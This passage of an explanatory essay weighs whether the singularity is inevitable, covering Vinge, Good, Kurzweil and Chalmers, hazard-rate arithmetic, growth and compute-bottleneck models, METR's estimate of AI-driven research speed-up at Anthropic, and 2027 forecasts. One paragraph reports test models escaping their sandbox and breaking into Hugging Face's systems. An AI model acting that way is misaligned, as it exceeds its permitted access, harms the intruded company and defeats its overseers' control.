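# Is the singularity inevitable, and must humans merge with machines to keep up?

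## What the singularity is and what "inevitable" could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive technological change beyond human prediction or control. Mathematicians, novelists and the heads of AI companies have discussed it on and off since the 1950s. Some of them also claim that it will come whatever anyone decides, and that people will then have to merge with machines or lose their place to them. The strength of these claims depends a good deal on what "singularity" and "inevitable" mean, and writers use both words in several senses.

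### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The word's first known use for technology is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers tend to quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, though Ulam reports only what the conversation "centered on". Just before that sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might shift and "the present curiosities in science may cease", which would be a different outcome from a singularity.

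The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that the first one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

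The modern use of the word goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The earliest example in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which predicted a change as impossible to see past as the "knotted space-time" of a black hole. Vinge wrote that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered a mind above the human level essential to the idea. In a 2001 interview that the SF Dictionary also quotes, he said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", since fast progress alone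 does not require anything smarter than a person.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then gave the word its largest audience and changed its meaning. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the Singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology. Kurzweil wrote that there will be no distinction between human and machine afterwards. He equates the Singularity with the merger more bluntly in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). There he describes people merging with AI by extending their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud", and adds, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He puts it around 2045. He also warns that the word is a metaphor, because exponential growth never becomes infinite, however steep it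 is.

### Three senses of "singularity"

*Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists at least six meanings of "singularity". Three of them are relevant to whether humans must merge with machines.

One meaning of "the singularity" is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because each generation of AI designs a better one in less time. In a 2007 survey of the rival schools of thought for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the strong version to nuclear fission, since each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that condition holds, the process continues until it hits physical limits or produces superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work.

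In another sense, the singularity is a limit to prediction. As Yudkowsky sets out the argument, you must play at the chess computer Deep Blue's level to know where it will move, so nobody can foresee what a mind above ours will do. This seems too strong in its absolute form, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict quite confidently who will win. The argument supports a more modest claim, that we cannot predict the details of such a future and that forecasts based on today's habits will fail. This limit depends on the observer as well as the machines, and Kurzweil uses that to soften the claim. He says the change will look like a rupture to "unenhanced" people, while those who merge with machines will gain understanding fast enough to adapt.

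In the remaining sense, which is Kurzweil's own, the singularity is the fusion of humans with machines. Merging here means joining a human mind to machine intelligence so closely that the two act as one agent. This could be done with an implant, by gradually replacing brain tissue, or by uploading, which means copying or transferring a mind from a brain to a computer.

These are separate events, and Kurzweil gives them different dates. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects AI to reach human level and "immediately soar past" it by 2029, and expects the Singularity by 2045. On Vinge's definition, the singularity would fall at or soon after the earlier date, while on Kurzweil's it comes about sixteen years later, when brains connect to the cloud. A world in which superintelligent machines run science and industry but no human ever takes an implant would fit Good's description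 of an intelligence explosion, but not the 2024 definition of the Singularity.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity includes merging with machines, so the argument "the singularity is coming, therefore we must merge" is circular if it uses the word in his sense. If "singularity" instead means an intelligence explosion, the conclusion does not follow without further argument. If anything, Good's text counts against the conclusion, because he expected the explosion to leave human intelligence "far behind".

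The explosion sense does not rule merging out, either. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the intimate interface is plainly merging. The network with its users is a borderline case, and improving the brain biologically requires no machine. Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, which means raising what a person can do through tools, interfaces or biology, was probably easier to achieve than pure AI. More than thirty years later, he seems to have misjudged which would come first, since the systems that executives now describe as the start of the singularity are AI models, not augmented people. Merging could still start an explosion, accompany one, follow one, or never happen.

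Yudkowsky objected to mixing the schools for a related reason. His three schools include accelerating change, with Kurzweil as its main advocate, in place of the fusion school used here. He argued that the modest forms of the three schools support one another but the strong forms conflict. Predicting what 2099 will be like by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the claims that such minds would be unpredictable and that they would speed up the trend. It is also inconsistent to use one school's smooth curve to set the date of the singularity and then use another's claim of unpredictability to dismiss questions about what happens next.

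### Five things "inevitable" can mean

The other word hides at least as much. Someone who calls the singularity inevitable might be making any of these claims:

- It is physically possible; no law of nature forbids it.
- It is bound to happen some day, with no limit on the date.
- It is bound to happen within n years, for some stated n.
- It is likely, given what people will probably choose.
- It is bound to happen whatever people choose.

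Physical possibility is the easiest sense of "inevitable" to defend. Evolution produced human brains without foresight, and it would be odd if they were at the limit of what matter can do. Vinge still considered the contrary case. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, he wrote, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and hardware might level off before a singularity could occur. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Yet he also wrote in the 1993 paper that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". That step from possibility to certainty needs an argument about competition to support it.

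In *On Inevitability*, a blog essay from August 2026, Fernando Borretti says the most common mistake is moving from "some day" to a policy for today. The word "inevitable", he writes, "quantifies over the entire future of humanity", and over so long a period almost anything will happen, including human extinction. A speaker can therefore start with a plausible claim, that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and end with "so we should build superintelligent AI today". Borretti compares this to reasoning that since I will die eventually, I may as well die now. The comparison is fair, because someone who grants that superintelligence will come some day has conceded nothing about when it comes, who builds it or what form it takes, and those questions are most of what is at stake for anyone alive now.

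Borretti proposes adding a time limit to claims of inevitability. He calls something "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. For example, one might claim that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level ability across the board) is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable. He rejects both claims, mainly because AI development is so concentrated, and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" By his count, two companies in one city push the frontier forward, spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and a small set of researchers moves between the leading laboratories.

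This concentration of spending is a good argument against one of the five claims, that the singularity is bound to happen soon whatever people choose. If a handful of organisations must keep spending on that scale, then a decision by them, or by the governments over them, would change the outcome, at least for the next several years. But it is a weak argument against the claim that people could stop and almost certainly won't, because we can infer very little from it about what those organisations will choose.

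Fatalism is the view that an outcome will occur whatever people choose. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows, often leads to fatalism. A forecast uses people's choices to predict the probable outcome. A fatalist and a forecaster can assign the same probability to the same event, but the forecaster's would change if the people concerned decided differently. I can be 99% sure that a careful driver will stop at the next red light because I expect her to choose to. If she decided not to, that probability would fall sharply, whereas no one's decision affects the probability of tomorrow's sunrise. Borretti likewise concludes that "Human action is not inevitable," unlike sunrises and conservation laws.

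Few writers are complete fatalists about the singularity. Vinge argued that nobody can prevent it, but added that we can influence how it happens because we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can decide how an avalanche starts.

### The arithmetic of "eventually"

Even the claim that the singularity will happen eventually, with no date given, depends on more assumptions than it seems to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the singularity has a 5% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of going ten years without it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that it happens within ten years is about 40%. Within fifty years the chance is 92%, and within a hundred it is over 99%. Any constant yearly chance above zero, however small, eventually brings the total close to 100%. People probably have this reasoning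 in mind when they say that something possible must happen sooner or later.

The yearly chance, which statisticians call the hazard rate, could instead halve every decade, from 5% a year in the first decade to 2.5% in the second and 1.25% in the third. The chance that the singularity has happened would then reach 40% after ten years, 54% after twenty and 59% after thirty, and level off near 64% however long the future lasts. If the rate fell smoothly instead of in steps, the ceiling would be about 52%. In either case, the singularity would remain possible every year, but there would be more than one chance in three that it never happened.

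A falling yearly chance does not always have this effect. If the chance is 1 in 20 in the first year, 1 in 21 in the second, 1 in 22 in the third and so on, the chance of no singularity after N years is 19/(19 + N), which slowly approaches zero.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, constant | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1 in 20, then 1 in 21, 1 in 22 ... | 34% | 72% | 84% | 100% |
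| 5%, halving every decade | 40% | 63% | 64% | 64% |

The event is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances, added up over all future years, grow without limit. In the halving case they add up to 1. Saying that the event will happen "eventually" therefore assumes that the yearly chance won't fall towards zero so fast that the total stays finite, and this assumption about history needs its own evidence. The chance could fall because of a lasting ban, a hardware plateau of the kind Vinge described, a collapse of industrial society, or the loss of interest in science that von Neumann feared. Acceleration could raise it, temporarily or permanently.

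Claiming that the singularity will happen by a particular date requires a much higher yearly chance than claiming that it will happen eventually. If the yearly chance is constant, it must be about 26% for someone to be 95% sure of an event within ten years, and about 45% for five years. Some people do hold views that strong about AI, but these are claims about the next few budgets, laws and research results, and the million-year perspective doesn't support them. The yearly chance also changes with what laboratories, investors and governments do.

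### The two questions, and AI in December 2026

In Vinge's sense, the singularity is greater-than-human machines driving change beyond our prediction or control. Is it inevitable in any sense stronger than "possible" or "likely if people carry on as they are"? And if such machines arrive, must humans merge with them to keep up, or are there other ways to keep a place in the world?

Some of the people best placed to know say that the singularity is already under way, although their wording varies. In July 2026 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold where AI can improve itself. In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported for Newsweek. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* explained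 the term as AI outrunning human control and comprehension. The word has no agreed threshold, so Altman could say that the singularity had arrived and five months later that it was still ahead, even though AI had not regressed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most careful case that the singularity has arrived. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quoted Vinge's 1993 definition and declared that "The singularity is here". His evidence is substantial. AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of engineers, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. AI has supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, and researchers have used it to design viruses from scratch. It also contributes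 to its own development. Clark, who acknowledges his own part in these events, calls the scientific results the "first signs" that AI may be capable of work at the frontier. Such signs are some way short of Vinge's point where our models must be discarded, and Clark goes on to use ordinary economic reasoning about the years ahead.

Control over AI is already imperfect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sanders notes that many researchers still doubt that a fast takeoff is close, citing limited computing power and energy, and the complexity of the real world. Altman regards full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, as a step not yet taken. He is not very confident that people could "push the button" on it without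 something going wrong, and he wants limits on how fast and how far it may go.

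## Accelerating progress and machines that improve machines

Writers who expect the singularity soon usually rely on one of two arguments about growth. Kurzweil extrapolates from history, arguing that technology will keep speeding up because it has done so for a very long time. Good describes a mechanism, a runaway process in which machines design better machines. The two arguments require different evidence, and either could be wrong even if the other is right, though people often treat them as one.

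### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the historical pattern the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off as it reaches its limits. But he argues that when one technology levels off, engineers turn to a successor that is just entering its steep phase, so overall progress stays exponential. His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits while the amount of calculation a dollar could buy kept multiplying. He expects technology in general to follow this pattern because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and he traces the pattern back to the beginnings of life.

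The trend in computing is real. For the longer history, Kurzweil relies on charts of milestones, such as the first cells, language, writing and the computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. The way people choose events can easily produce such a chart by accident. Suppose a historian picks three great events from between a million and 100,000 years ago, three from between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on down to the last few years. The gaps between events will shrink steadily and reach zero at the present day. A scholar following the same rule in 1500 would have found that they reached zero in 1500. People do tend to remember the past roughly like this, because they know more about recent times and divide them more finely.

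In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) doubted that technological progress had sped up at all. Nordmann, a philosopher of science born in 1956, compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. He had mainly seen the arrival of computers and the birth-control pill. Readers commented on the article with long lists of what he had left out, including mobile phones, satellite navigation and MRI scans. Nordmann's list is selective too, so it can't show that progress has slowed, but it does show how much the apparent pace of progress depends on who picks the milestones.

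His point about Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, is stronger. Nordmann noted that it held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to stay on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) cites economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. To maintain the pace of doubling, the industry therefore needed roughly eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7% a year. The doublings stayed on schedule because companies kept spending more on research, which they could have stopped doing.

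A projection from a past trend is only as reliable as the reason for expecting the trend to continue. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026. That year is almost over, and about eight billion people are alive. The United Nations projection he cites levels off near eleven billion by 2100. Nordmann gives the example of the speed at which people could send signals from the brain to a computer, which rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts projected that it would match speech by 2020, without considering how hard the user had to concentrate to send each bit.

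Kurzweil could reply that a new S-curve has always taken over before, which is true of computing so far but not of every field. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil's law describes the fields where a successor did appear, but it doesn't explain why one must appear in time. As one of Nordmann's readers wrote, a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence, and the real question is whether people can build an AI that improves itself.

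### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. From this, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. People might never use a machine to design a better one, even if it could. A series of ever better machines can also level off. If the first scores 100 on some scale, the second 150, the third 175, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine scores higher than the last but none reaches 200.

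Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument with three explicit premises so that a critic can see which step to deny. The equivalence premise is that AI of at least human level will exist "before long", by which he means within centuries. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow within decades. The amplification premise is that, within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters".

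Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back, for example, or people could decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. He deliberately avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because that would reduce his argument to the tautology that a singularity will happen unless it is prevented. He also writes that nothing internal to AI research can rule out defeaters. His conclusion is therefore conditional. It concerns what intelligent systems are able to do and leaves open whether they will want to or have the chance.

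Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as a human does. Some critics deny that any computer could do this. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, say that a perfect simulation might still lack understanding. Chalmers answered the second group by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to the right algorithms and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Companies have since reached or passed human level in many kinds of intellectual work by training networks on text and practice problems, without simulating a brain. The equivalence premise therefore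 looks much more plausible than it did, and most of the dispute is now about amplification.

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which requires no gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky described the idea in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of research, and human-level AIs take over the research, then after two years they run twice as fast. The next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and the next three months. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers points out that physics forbids this, since energy is finite, but adds that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits. A process that stopped at those limits could still far surpass human brains.

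### A growth model for the loop

Yudkowsky's version assumes that each improvement is as easy to find as the last. Economists' models of research drop that assumption. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

where *a* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress; if it is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

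While humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software is also a bigger research staff: a program that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. *E* then rises in step with *S*, and the formula becomes

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the software's growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant, and if β is larger, it falls even though AI is doing all the work.

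Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the last, which corresponds to λ − β of about 0.32. The doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 60 months. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes as long as the last, and the growth rate falls if each takes 10% longer.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Software 1,000 times better (10 doublings) | A million times better (20 doublings) | Infinitely many doublings |
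|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54 months | 59 months | 60 months |
| 100% | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 110% | 16 years | 57 years | never |

The model stops describing anything real well before it reaches infinity at 60 months. The eighth doubling would take about two and a half months and the thirtieth about 14 hours, although training a new generation of models can take months. A model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad reports, has the same fault. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18, so all the growth beyond a thousandfold happens in the last three days. Such a curve is best read as a claim about the early doublings only.

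Whether the loop starts to accelerate is therefore a separate question from how many doublings it completes before something else limits it. A loop that stalled after ten doublings would never reach a mathematical singularity, but it would still make the software about a thousand times better.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. He argues that the hypothesis starts with a low probability because few things in history have accelerated for as long as it requires, so its defenders need strong evidence rather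 than a few suggestive considerations.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly. He cites the eighteenfold drop in semiconductor research productivity as evidence that computing follows the same pattern.

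All of this is evidence that β is above zero, which the growth model already assumes. The important question is whether β exceeds λ, and past data can give a rough answer. When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. By this test, Thorstad's semiconductor example counts against his argument. From 1971 to 2014, computing hardware doubled about 21 times, while effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The ratio is about five, far above the threshold of one. If better chips could have done the work of chip researchers and nothing else had been in short supply, progress would have accelerated.

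*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest attempt at the same calculation for AI software. Forethought collected estimates of how fast AI programs become more efficient. For language models, the computing power needed to train to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range five to fourteen), and the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought settled on six months for both. It compared this rate with growth in the number of researchers, found that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, and concluded that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

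The estimate is shaky, partly because other kinds of program improve at very different speeds, from 25 days per doubling for systems that play the video game *Dota* to about 15 months for image recognition. Almost half the classes of algorithm in one survey had barely improved in decades. The estimate also measures effort by headcount, but laboratories' computing power for experiments grew very fast over those years too. If that growth caused part of the progress, the researchers contributed less and the true ratio is lower. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the continuing disagreement among experts to flawed data and models of this kind and calls for better tests. A commenter on *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later attempt to forecast the size of an explosion, objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were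 guesses by five laboratory employees.

Thorstad can also say that a ratio measured over the past decade may not last. This is his strongest point, and a fair one, because an explosion needs favourable returns to continue through many doublings that nobody has yet observed. But he argues against a narrower claim than Vinge's singularity, since machines could escape human control well before they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than us.

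Thorstad also questions what these arguments measure as "intelligence". On some accounts, AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, a figure that comes simply from doubling every two years. The growth model avoids that problem by measuring research output on given chips, but a millionfold gain in *S* might then be a much smaller gain in anything we would call intelligence.

### Whether scarce computing power stalls the loop

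AI researchers, human or artificial, need to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might mostly wait in a queue. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ (rho), for how well one input can stand in for another. With equal weight on labour *L* and computing power *K*, research output *Y* follows

*Y*^ρ = ½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ

When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2⁵ = 32, which matches the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* On this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress at most about thirtyfold.

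Small changes in ρ change the ceiling a great deal. It is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1, and there is no ceiling at ρ = 0. In a post quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that any acceleration could only last "until we become bottlenecked on compute". But it also admitted that it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. It relied instead on evidence from other parts of the economy, which may be a poor guide.

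*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives two conditions for an explosion. Labour must be able to substitute readily for computing power, and self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The paper's baseline estimate found that labour did substitute readily, but a second estimate, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, suggested the opposite. Which estimate is right depends mainly on whether researchers can learn enough about big models from small experiments. If they can, cleverer researchers can get more from each chip, but cleverness helps much less if every useful test has to be as large as the latest model.

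Forethought argues that the bottleneck eases as software improves, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, as they have in the past. That is plausible up to a point. But even if the speedup could never exceed thirtyfold, a year at that pace would bring thirty years of software progress at the old rate, so the transition would still be fast. Scarce chips are a good reason not to believe that progress will become infinite, but a much weaker reason to expect business as usual.

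### Acceleration at Anthropic

Until recently this was nearly all theory, because AI did little of the research. The main new evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

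The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain that difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

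METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

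To double the pace of AI progress, researchers themselves must speed up by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute still grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3. Cotra allows for two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers must speed up roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about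 twelvefold.

Cotra takes this as a sign that progress could compound very fast, and calls superintelligence within a year the "naive" extrapolation. But in the same calculation, a tenfold gain in labour produced only a twofold gain in progress, because limited computing power and harder ideas held it back. One year of faster growth is also too little to tell whether AI progress is speeding itself up or has made a single large jump, as any good new tool might cause. If it is speeding itself up, the rate should keep rising as AI takes on more of the work.

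Even so, METR's finding suggests that AI-driven acceleration is not a distant prospect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company said it "may imminently meet" in a securities filing the week of METR's report. After reading the report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

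### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the best humans and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

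The group infers from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. It combines several estimates of when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gives the end of 2027 or a little earlier. Extending the trend in how much faster laboratory staff say they work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7, and a later date if the runs must also match the much smaller speed-up of May 2026.

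These are serious forecasts with published methods, but they have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By November they put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, a speed-up of this size by November had less than a 4% chance. They say they have not worked out why the model was wrong.

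Others had made the same mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasts were too low, so their errors are no reason to relax, but they are a reason to treat any particular month in 2027 as very uncertain, especially since several of the new forecasts rely on a single partly redacted report about one company.

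### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change more slowly because its pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Even if AI designs promising drugs in an afternoon, clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how institutions could speed up such trials safely, and they criticise "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. Two of them developed the basis for this argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, which transformed the world without behaving like a new species.

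Slow adoption limits how fast AI changes medicine, law or construction, but it has less effect on the loop in which AI improves AI. Software research happens inside a few companies that can use a new model the day they finish training it, without waiting for a regulator's trial or persuading customers. An intelligence explosion could start and finish in the laboratories while hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt the previous year's system. Slow adoption might affect the laboratories indirectly by limiting the revenue they need to buy chips, though investors have been willing to fund them well ahead of revenue.

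Most tests of AI research ability use tasks where a computer can check success, and Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. If people still have to choose what to investigate, their pace will limit how much the loop of AI improving AI can speed up. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 in effect depends on the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks closing within about a year.

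Even if λ turns out to be well above β, the formula gives only the speed of progress once AI is doing the research. It has no term for the decisions to set AI to that work, buy the chips and keep them running, which are among Chalmers's defeaters. Lifland and his colleagues evidently think people can still make those decisions, since they urge an industry-wide pause in the same post in which they forecast the explosion. The claim that somebody is bound to start the loop needs a further argument, such as one about rivalry. A strong loop does leave people less time to decide. In the 80% example, software is about 150 times better after four years and a million times better three weeks before the end of the fifth.

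## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

One argument that somebody is bound to build self-improving AI comes from the history of invention. If each invention appears soon after earlier ones make it possible, then AI that does its own research comes next, and any one laboratory's decision matters little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most forceful recent version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company working towards full automation, meaning AI and robots doing virtually all paid work without human help. Their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least "to a first approximation". In their view, people can speed up or delay a technology, but they will end up with roughly the same technologies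 in roughly the same order.

### The evidence from Mechanize

Inventions depend on earlier ones. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could light a house with it. Barnett and colleagues call this order the "tech tree", a term used in strategy games where players must research one technology to unlock the next. They argue that people discover the tree rather than design it.

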